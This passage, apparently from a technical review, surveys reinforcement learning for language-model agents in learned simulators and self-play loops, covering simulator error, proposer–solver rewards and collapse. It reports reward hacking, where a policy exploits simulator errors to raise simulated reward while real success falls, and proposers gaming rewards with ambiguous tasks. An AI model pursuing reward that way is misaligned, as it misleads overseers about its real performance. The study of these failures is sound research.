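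The WebArena result is harder to interpret. The test has only 165 tasks, so the rise from 6.5% to 11.7% means about nine more tasks solved. The paper's text gives success rates above 30%, but the highest in its table is 14.5%. Training on real websites was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers could run only four sessions at a time, some attempts failed for technical reasons, and the grader misjudged some tasks. The comparison mostly shows how hard it is to run reinforcement learning on real websites. DreamGym needed a third to a fifth of the time and computing effort that training on real websites did.

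### A simulator of the open web

DreamGym has a separate simulator for each environment. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained a more general one on over a million browsing records from the open web. Some came from crawlers that clicked at random, and others from agents that explored websites or carried out tasks. When a judge model scored how accurately the simulator predicted the effects of actions, the largest version got 71 out of 100, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1.

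Xiao and colleagues then had an agent attempt tasks in the simulator and trained policies to imitate 8,000 of the successful attempts. On WebArena, the success rate rose from 9.8% to 20.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 15.1% to 24.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that simulated experience can teach skills that work on functioning websites. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, in which the policy returns to the simulator thousands of times and has more chances to find the simulator's faults.

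The researchers report that the simulator's predictions tend to be too optimistic and to suit the agent's action. The simulator also has trouble writing detailed content, such as scientific articles.

### How prediction errors build up

A simulator can predict most steps correctly and still mislead the policy over a whole task. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simulators on tens of thousands of attempts per environment. Their 7-billion-parameter WebShop simulator predicted the next page exactly 79% of the time. If errors were independent, it would get ten pages in a row right only about 9% of the time. But many errors don't affect the result, so the researchers also took the actions agents chose in the simulator and replayed them in the real shop. These replayed attempts succeeded 20% of the time on average, compared with 30% when agents used the real shop from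 the start. In ALFWorld, where the simulator predicted over 99% of steps exactly, replayed attempts did almost as well as real ones.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, measured the build-up more directly. They had models predict the same final result from one to ten steps earlier, so that only the distance changed. The usual method feeds each prediction into the next. Theirs writes a summary of the starting state and then lists, in one pass, what each action changes. The accuracy scores out of 100 for ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and CEO-Bench, a simulated business, were:

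| Environment and method | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, step by step | 94.5 | 84.7 | 73.7 |
| ScienceWorld, one pass | 96.4 | 92.5 | 89.4 |
| CEO-Bench, step by step | 92.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| CEO-Bench, one pass | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

The two methods differ in more than whether they reuse their own predictions. In a fairer comparison on CEO-Bench, both kinds of model wrote summaries and had the same training. Accuracy fell by 20 points over ten steps with step-by-step prediction and by 16 points with one-pass prediction. Reusing predictions therefore seems to explain only about a fifth of the decline. The rest probably reflects how hard it is to predict a distant result.

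The researchers also inserted a false fact, a loss of $5,000 a week, into the summary of a company's state. This lowered the step-by-step model's score by 8 to 14 points at every distance, so the error persisted but didn't grow steadily. The one-pass model's score fell by 1.7 points on average.

In another test, which may matter more for training, the researchers described three possible futures for companies, such as rapid growth or cost cutting, and asked models to predict the result of one strategy. Models that worked directly from the raw history were worse at telling the futures apart than a forecast that ignored the strategy. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between the outcomes of actions, so a simulator could be accurate on average and still teach the policy little about which action to choose.

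Wang, Gao and colleagues didn't use their models to train a policy. Their one-pass method needs all the actions in advance, whereas a policy chooses each action after seeing the response to the previous one. A simulator could restart from the beginning at every step, but they didn't test this.

### How the policy exploits the simulator

The policy can learn which of the simulating model's errors increase its reward, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls model exploitation. This is a greater danger than random errors, which would mostly make the reward noisier.

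Suppose comparing products carefully succeeds 60% of the time in both the real shop and the simulator. Buying the first result succeeds 20% of the time in the real shop but 90% in the simulator, because the simulator tends to generate a first result that matches the request. Training in the simulator therefore favours buying the first result. As the policy switches to that strategy, its simulated success rate rises from 60% to 90% while its real one falls from 60% to 20%. This is a form of reward hacking in which the environment is at fault as well as the grader.

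There is some evidence that when policies keep training on one unchanging simulator, their training rewards can rise while their performance elsewhere falls. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that found this, and *LOGIGEN* (2026) found it with a simulated customer. The policy's training reward stayed high, but its success rate with a different model playing the customer rose and then fell. The policy held up better when the simulated customer's replies varied more during training. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text simulators, reports that a simulator's responses also become less like those of any real environment when the policy reaches situations absent from the simulator's training data.

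Chen, Zhao and colleagues prove that a gain in the simulator carries over to the real environment if it is large enough. It has to exceed a penalty for large changes to the policy plus this penalty for simulator errors:

penalty = 2 × [r ÷ (1 − γ) + 2γs ÷ (1 − γ)²]

Here r is the largest error in the predicted reward, s is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, and the maximum reward is 1. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, and a value of 0.9 corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead. At that value, if r and s are both 0.01, the penalty is 3.8, but a policy can earn at most 1 per task, so the proof guarantees nothing. Even with perfect rewards, s would have to stay below about 0.0003 to guarantee that a simulated gain of 0.1 carries over to the real environment. DreamGym did much better in practice than this worst-case result, but the worst case is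 still relevant because training pushes the policy towards errors that raise its reward.

The simulator's errors also limit what the policy can learn. If the real shop's search engine ignores price limits and the simulator's training data never showed this, the policy can't learn it from simulated practice. Even so, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that simulated training beat real training on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) claims that policies trained with deliberately difficult simulated situations surpassed those trained only in real environments. A simulator can offer more consistent or more varied practice than a real environment, which helps with skills the policy could practise anywhere but not with facts the simulator lacks.

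### Whether a little real interaction is enough

Developers might train mostly in the simulator and use a little real experience to correct its errors. DreamGym's results support this on WebShop and ALFWorld. Adding 5,000 real transitions raised average success by about 8 points on each, and the resulting policies did better than those trained on 80,000 real transitions without the simulator. On WebArena, the extra data made no difference with GRPO and added about one point with another algorithm. The main results don't include a policy trained on 5,000 real transitions alone, so they don't show how much of the final performance came from the simulator.

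The correction will probably work on errors that the policy exploits. If the policy has learned a trick that works only in the simulator, it will use the trick often, and those attempts will fail in the real environment. But at ten steps per attempt, 5,000 transitions make only about 500 attempts, so a situation that arises once in 1,000 attempts, such as a payment that goes through twice, would probably not appear. The correction also changes only the policy, so the policy could learn the trick again if training returns to the same simulator.

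Real information can also help before the policy goes wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues started simulated WebShop attempts from real search results, then replayed GPT-4o's actions in WebShop itself. The replayed actions' success rate rose from 56% to nearly 100% of GPT-4o's normal rate. The search results listed which products existed, the information the simulator was least able to guess. This was one agent in one shop, but it suggests that developers should use real interaction to supply facts that a model can't work out.

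### Clean programs and a messy world

Environments that execute actions can be unrealistic too. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) points out that generated programs usually come with clear requests and tools that always work. Real customers leave out details or change their minds, and real tools fail, return incomplete results or give wrong information.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in generated programs and tested it on six kinds of customer service and booking task, with and without these problems. The average success rates, in percent, were:

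| Training | Clean test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Clean environments | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| Clean and noisy environments | 29.9 | 25.9 |

The policy trained in clean environments kept most of its improvement when tested with noise, but scored 6.5 points lower than in the clean test. Adding noise to training closed more than a third of that gap without lowering the clean score.

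The system added noise to at most half of the attempts at each task, and increased it only when the policy did almost as well with noise as without it. It also calculated advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts, so that an attempt wasn't penalized just because a tool had failed. On food-delivery tasks, putting noise in every attempt cut success in the noisy test from 21.5% to 13.3%, compared with 11.8% for the untrained model.

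A language model generated the noise during training by altering the user's behaviour and the tools' responses, and the test contained similar kinds of problem. The experiment shows that policies trained in clean, program-based environments can be fragile, but it does not show how they would perform with real customers. It also suggests a useful design in which a program executes the actions and a model introduces occasional failures.

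### When a simulator is worth having

Simulators are most useful when real actions are slow, expensive or impossible to undo. Live websites limit how often a program can visit them, and a policy that learns by trial and error could place orders or delete accounts. A working copy of the site avoids these problems, but a simple one costs $20,000 to build, which may be hard to justify for a few tasks. A copy also has errors, but they are the same every time and a programmer can find them in the code.

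A simulator can also help after training, when an agent is about to do something irreversible. Li, Wang and colleagues let agents preview a purchase before paying and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to two previews, GPT-4-turbo's success rate on WebShop rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, while GPT-5's rose only from 51.0% to 53.3%. More previews didn't reliably help.

When actions can be executed safely and with little compute, a learned simulator adds errors for little benefit. A database can look up an airline seat far faster than a language model can write a plausible response, and Lean can check a proof exactly. In Plesner and colleagues' coding experiment, where a computer could have run the tests, policies did worse when a model predicted the results.

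## Tasks the model sets for itself

Self-play needs no separate source of tasks. One model, or two copies of it, acts as both a *proposer*, which writes tasks, and a *solver*, which attempts them, and training rewards both roles. A proposer can in principle keep inventing new kinds of task throughout training, while a human-written puzzle generator can only make harder puzzles of the same kind.

### Why self-play worked in Go

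AlphaZero became stronger than any human at Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go are complete, so a computer can work out exactly what follows from any move and determine the winner from the final position. The opponent improves with the player, so the program wins about half its games, and training needs both wins and losses.

Few language tasks have all of this. A customer's refund request, unlike Python, has no complete set of rules. A mathematics question may have one right answer that the proposer doesn't know. The opponent is the hardest to reproduce. A Go player can beat a stronger opponent only by playing better, but a proposer can defeat the solver with a question that is ambiguous, impossible or pointlessly long, and the solver learns nothing useful from it.

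David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argued for this direction in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the essay as a call to rely less on fixed human datasets and more on data that systems generate by exploring. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and suggests that a system more intelligent than people may have little left to learn from human tasks.

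That day has not clearly come, since experts can still write office tasks that leading models fail. The cost of those tasks is a more immediate reason to try self-play. But most self-play research covers subjects with checkable answers, according to a literature survey by Yu and colleagues, so little of it addresses the work that developers pay experts to do.

### How Absolute Zero sets and checks tasks

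Zhao and colleagues trained a single model in both roles, using Python as the grader. Every task comes from a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program puts the letters of a word in alphabetical order, so that "stone" becomes "enost". The solver can face three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
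| Deduction | The program and "stone" | The output | Compares the answer with "enost" |
| Abduction | The program and "enost" | An input that gives this output | Runs the program on the answer, so "notes" also passes |
| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, and a short description | The program | Runs the answer on further inputs that the solver hasn't seen |

A round of training works as follows:

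1. The proposer reads several of its earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs in two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes the answer key.
3. The solver attempts the task, and Python checks its answers.
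4. The training algorithm updates the model on both roles together.

The proposer can therefore write a program whose output it couldn't predict, because running the program in Python gives the answer.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds, since such tasks teach it nothing, and otherwise earns:

proposer's reward = 1 − solver's pass rate

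With eight attempts, a task earns a reward of 0.875 if the solver passes it once, 0.5 if four times, and 0.125 if seven times. The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver barely manages, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. It also doesn't distinguish tasks that are hard because they need a new idea from those that are hard because the program is long and messy.

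### What Absolute Zero achieved

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised for code started with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised its score from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although it had practised no mathematics problems. Its average of the two scores was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 mathematics problems.

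Larger models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

The mathematics gain should be treated with caution, because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the general 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.0% on the same mathematics tests, and Absolute Zero brought the untuned version to about 38.4%. Some of the untuned version's 10.9-point gain may therefore come from learning to present an answer properly. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 3.2 points on average, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written mathematics problems. It also occasionally wrote reasoning that concerned the researchers, and they called for safety training in future work.

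"Zero data" refers only to the training tasks. People still wrote the pretraining text, designed Python, chose the three kinds of task and listed the forbidden packages.

### R-Zero's majority vote

R-Zero, another system from 2025, does without execution. Its proposer writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe its proposer's reward, which depends on the share of attempts that give the most common answer:

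proposer's reward = the smaller of (share) and (1 − share), minus a penalty for repetition

The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts agree, so it learns to produce questions that the solver answers inconsistently. Majority votes are unreliable on these questions. Suppose five of eight attempts make the same mistake and three are right. The wrong answer becomes the label, and GRPO gives each wrong attempt an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29, so training makes the mistake more common. As the questions get harder, more of the labels are likely to be wrong, and nothing in the training loop can detect the errors.

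R-Zero works well at first. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% in three rounds. Absolute Zero reached only 46.4%, perhaps because R-Zero practised mathematics directly. But by the fifth round, R-Zero's accuracy had fallen to 42.9%, almost its starting level. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.2% to 54.7% and then fell to 53.1%.

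### Removing the filter on training data

R-Zero differs from Absolute Zero in several ways at once, so its decline doesn't show which part of self-play failed. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, changed the parts separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short Python programs and predict their output, and varied:

- The filter. When it was on, a task entered the training data only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. When it was off, every response that the system could parse went in.
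- The solver's reward. This was either 1 for matching the program's real output or the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer, right or wrong.
- The proposer's reward. This rose as the solver's accuracy fell. The researchers measured accuracy against either the real output or the output that the proposer claimed.

They also built a controlled twin of the task in a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression gives a single whole number. The model had never seen this language in pretraining, and its programs can't have ambiguous outputs. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 14% on the Python task and 53% on the twin. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

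| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71 | 61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

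Every combination of rewards worked with the filter on, even the one that never compared an answer with the real output. Without the filter, every Python run fell below 1%.

The collapses had two causes. When the reward was agreement, all 16 attempts converged on the same answer after about 200 steps, regardless of the program. Each attempt then earned the full reward, so every advantage was zero and training could no longer correct the policy. When the reward used the real output, the proposer filled the training data with programs that had no single correct output, for example because they printed items in an order that changed between runs. The reward then depended on chance, so the solver could not learn from it.

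The twin separates these causes because its tiny language can't produce ambiguous answers. The solver rewarded for agreement collapsed there too, so ambiguous programs can't be the whole explanation. The solver rewarded for the real output stayed close to its starting accuracy. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the filter, but this is true only of the Python task. They explain the exception by saying that the language already rules out the answers the filter would remove.

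The twin's test had 150 problems, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way. The falls to 38% and 18% are clear, but the rises to between 60% and 63% are only suggestive.

The filter also runs the programs, so even the stable run that used claimed outputs and agreement got information from Python about which tasks had a definite answer. That run shows that a solver can do without an answer key if something outside the model checks the questions, but not that a fully closed loop is stable.

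### When a better-informed proposer made things worse

When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster with a proposer whose reward depended on real outputs than with one that relied on its own claims. A proposer rewarded on real outputs should set better tasks, and Pu and colleagues call this result the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They think the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts could more easily converge on one answer.

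The evidence for the paradox is weak. Both Python runs ended near zero, so they differed only in speed. On the twin, the better-informed proposer led to higher final accuracy, 38% compared with 18%. The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. A safer conclusion is that improving the proposer can't make up for a solver whose reward has no connection to the truth.

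### How much leakage the loop tolerates

Pu and colleagues next let a fraction of the failed programs through the filter, using the two rewards that didn't refer to real outputs. When 5% of failures got through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but only 0.4% when 40% did.

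Averaging over a broader set of tests would have hidden this failure. At 40% leakage, the model's average score across several kinds of coding problems was 32.9%, slightly above the 31.3% it started with, because it still did well enough on problems unlike those it trained on.

This seems less tolerant of errors than the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, in which a coding policy still performed well when a fifth of its groups had reversed scores. Their problems were fixed, while here each bad task can influence the tasks that the proposer writes next. The leakage rate also understates the share of bad tasks. If 80% of the proposer's programs fail and 40% of the failures get through, there are 32 bad tasks for every 20 good ones.

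Starting the leakage later didn't prevent the harm. After 150 steps with a strict filter, the researchers let 5% of failures through, and accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the run that stayed strict. Oddly, this did more harm than 5% leakage from the start, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Even with the strict filter, the solver stopped improving after about step 440. It learned quickly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly while it practised old tasks. By about step 440, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the training data.

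### Hidden repetition

A proposer runs out of useful tasks partly because it keeps rewording the same ones. A question about how many chickens and rabbits have a given number of heads and legs needs the same equations as one about bicycles and cars with a given number of wheels. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch, so it would treat these as different questions. It also has no record of earlier rounds.

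Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare R-Zero's new questions with the most similar earlier ones. The share it classified as repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run, even as R-Zero's own measure of repetition improved.

The R-Diverse system compares questions by how they are solved instead of how they are worded. A coding model turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and another model converts the program into a list of numbers, which the system compares with those of past questions. The proposer loses reward if its new question is too similar to any one past question, or to past questions on average. The solver also trains on some old questions so that it doesn't forget how to solve them.

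With these changes, the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 50.7% on mathematics after three rounds and 52.6% after five. R-Zero had fallen to 42.9% by the fifth round. Without the memory of past questions, the final score was 49.6%, and without the comparison of methods it was 50.5%.

R-Diverse trains its solver for only 75 steps over five rounds, which provides little evidence about long runs. More than half of the questions it generated were still repeats, and the method depends on two outside models to recognise repeats.

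*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) uses a map of mathematics instead. Its system, Prism, sorts about 12,500 problems from the MATH dataset into 128 groups by meaning, then gives the proposer a bonus for questions in groups it has rarely covered. Prism beat R-Zero by almost 4 points on AMC. But people wrote the problems that define the map, and the proposer gets no extra reward for kinds of mathematics the map leaves out.

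In a small experiment, Yu and colleagues found that human-written examples can widen the range of requests a model proposes. They had models write 1,000 requests and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 produced the equivalent of 12.0 and 11.1 kinds. Drawing on a whole set of human-written examples raised the figure to 29.1, more than the 20.0 in the examples themselves. These figures measure the variety of the requests, not their usefulness for training.

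### Whether a closed loop can add information

There is a general argument that self-play must run out. If a model writes the questions, the answers and the grades, all its training data comes from its own weights and some random numbers. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, says that processing data can't increase what it reveals about something else:

information about the world in the generated data ≤ information about the world in the weights

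A model in a closed loop therefore can't learn which boots a shop has in size 9, however many questions it generates. If its weights don't contain the fact, its generated data won't either, except through a lucky guess that it can't recognise as correct.

The result doesn't rule out improvement by the model. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so in this sense AlphaZero's games added no information to the rules, yet training on those games produced a far better player. The inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to work out what follows from what a system already knows.

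Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, base their account of self-play on the fact that some problems are much easier to create than to solve. A proposer can quickly multiply the primes 3,607 and 3,803 and give the solver the product, 13,717,421, to factor. The proposer then has a hard question with a known answer, even if it couldn't have solved the question itself.

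They use a measure called *epiplexity*, which splits data into two parts from the point of view of a learner with limited computing power. One part is the structure that the learner has to store to predict the data well, and the other is what still looks random to it. A sentence repeated a million times has little of either. A million random digits look entirely random, so they have no structure to learn. Useful training data lies between these extremes, and where it lies depends on the learner. A rough estimate is:

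learnable information ≈ sum over all tokens of (surprise at first sight − surprise after training)

Liu and colleagues applied this measure to tasks like those in Absolute Zero and found much more learnable information in induction tasks than in the other two kinds. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated sharply instead of growing. This agrees with the declines in other experiments, but these were small tests. The researchers acknowledge that few people have validated the measure, and that learnable structure isn't always useful for solving tasks.

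### Three ways around the limit

Running a program gives the model information from outside its weights. If the model has wrongly learned that Python rounds 2.5 up to 3, running the code once can correct the error, because Python returns 2. Even when the model has learned every rule, execution provides results that it couldn't have worked out reliably. But a Python interpreter provides information only about Python and whatever its programs calculate, not about how a judge would read a contract.

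Documents can supply facts of that kind. In SPICE, a system from 2025, the proposer writes questions based on passages from a collection of documents. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to an information gap between the two roles, since a proposer with the passage can set and check a question whose answer the solver doesn't have. The loop is no longer closed, because people wrote the documents. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed collection will also run out eventually, so the proposer should look for new documents that address the solver's current failures. They call this a major unsolved challenge, since the model has to detect gaps in its own knowledge.

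Extra computation is the only one of the three that brings in nothing from outside the model. A vote over many answers is often more accurate than a single answer, and the model can learn to give the majority answer on its first attempt. This probably explains much of R-Zero's early gain. This method works only on questions where the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Once the solver reliably gives the majority answer, it can learn nothing more from the vote.

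### Knowing when to stop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six such loops, including Absolute Zero, R-Zero and R-Diverse, for 15 rounds each. In all six, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. R-Diverse, which had improved steadily over five rounds, therefore seems to have postponed the decline instead of preventing it.

In one loop based on R-Zero, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The model had lost abilities as well as reliability, since the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. The average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

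These levels look too low, because the untrained model scores 68.0% on MATH problems elsewhere in the paper. In this run, the researchers accepted only exact matches with the answer key, which may explain the difference. If so, part of the decline could come from a change in how the model wrote its answers.

To predict the decline, they train a small language model on the text of one round and measure how well it predicts the next:

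information gain = average surprise at the new round − average surprise at the previous round

If the small model predicts the new questions and answers as easily as the old ones, the new round probably contains little new information. In all six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two rounds in a row below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% for continuing to the end, and was within a point of the accuracy at the best possible stopping time.

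The measure detects novelty but not quality. A proposer that began writing gibberish would score highly, since it is hard to predict. The gain can also be near zero when the new questions differ from the old ones but are more repetitive, because the two effects cancel. The measure worked in these runs, but a proposer might learn to exploit it.

The same study found that adding carefully chosen external data after the stopping point allowed the loop to resume learning, raising average mathematics accuracy from 53.6% to 55.7%.

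### The longest run and what it relied on

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest sustained improvement of these 2026 experiments. Its system had the fixed goal of proving as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean. It ran for more than 230 rounds and was still solving new problems after about 8 million attempts.

For each theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. The solver attempts both eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. A third copy of the model, the *Guide*, scores how relevant and how clearly stated the new theorem is. The proposer's reward is:

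reward = difficulty score × Guide's score

The difficulty score is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the pass rate, as in Absolute Zero.

The two additions keep the proposer's problems relevant to the target theorems. Without the targets or the Guide, the proposer wrote many difficult problems, but the solver proved no more targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. With the targets but no Guide, the proposer increasingly wrote long statements of the form "A or B or C", which eventually made up over 80% of its theorems, compared with less than 10% of the targets. These gave the solver more theorems it could learn from but helped less with the targets.

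Training the solver with a fixed proposer, which Bailey and colleagues compare to AlphaProof's method, beat ordinary reinforcement learning. It did worse than training the proposer too, because the solver soon learned to solve every problem the fixed proposer wrote.

The researchers estimate from the shape of the curves that the full system would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets, about 7 points more than ordinary reinforcement learning. They estimate 65.5% for the system without the Guide. This 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which the estimates vary when they leave out some of the data, though the full system was ahead throughout training.

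Self-play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. But self-play had 8 million attempts and ordinary reinforcement learning had 4 million, so the extra attempts may explain some of the difference.

The 7-billion-parameter model also overtook a related model with 671 billion parameters. The larger model had four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one had 6.3 million in total, or about 1,900 per target, including attempts at its own practice theorems. This shows that long training on particular problems can make up for a model's smaller size when solving them. The researchers scored the system on the same theorems it was trying to solve, so the result doesn't show that it became better at proving others. This limitation hardly matters to someone who wants only those proofs, since Lean has checked them.

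The run depended on a good deal of outside input:

- Lean checked every proof.
- The target theorems came from a dataset that software had translated from existing mathematics problems, and GPT-5 mini removed those that a translation error had made impossible.
- The starting model had already had large-scale reinforcement learning in Lean.
- The researchers wrote the Guide's instructions by watching a long test run, finding faults in the proposed theorems and telling the Guide to mark them down.
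- GPT-4.1 mini supplied 2,048 examples to teach the Guide its output format.

Lean also makes the proposer's job unusually easy, since a theorem needs no answer key or tests. Bailey and colleagues suggest that for coding, the proposer could write the unit tests along with the problem. These tests could contain the same mistakes as the model-written tests in generated environments, and the solver would learn to satisfy the faulty tests.
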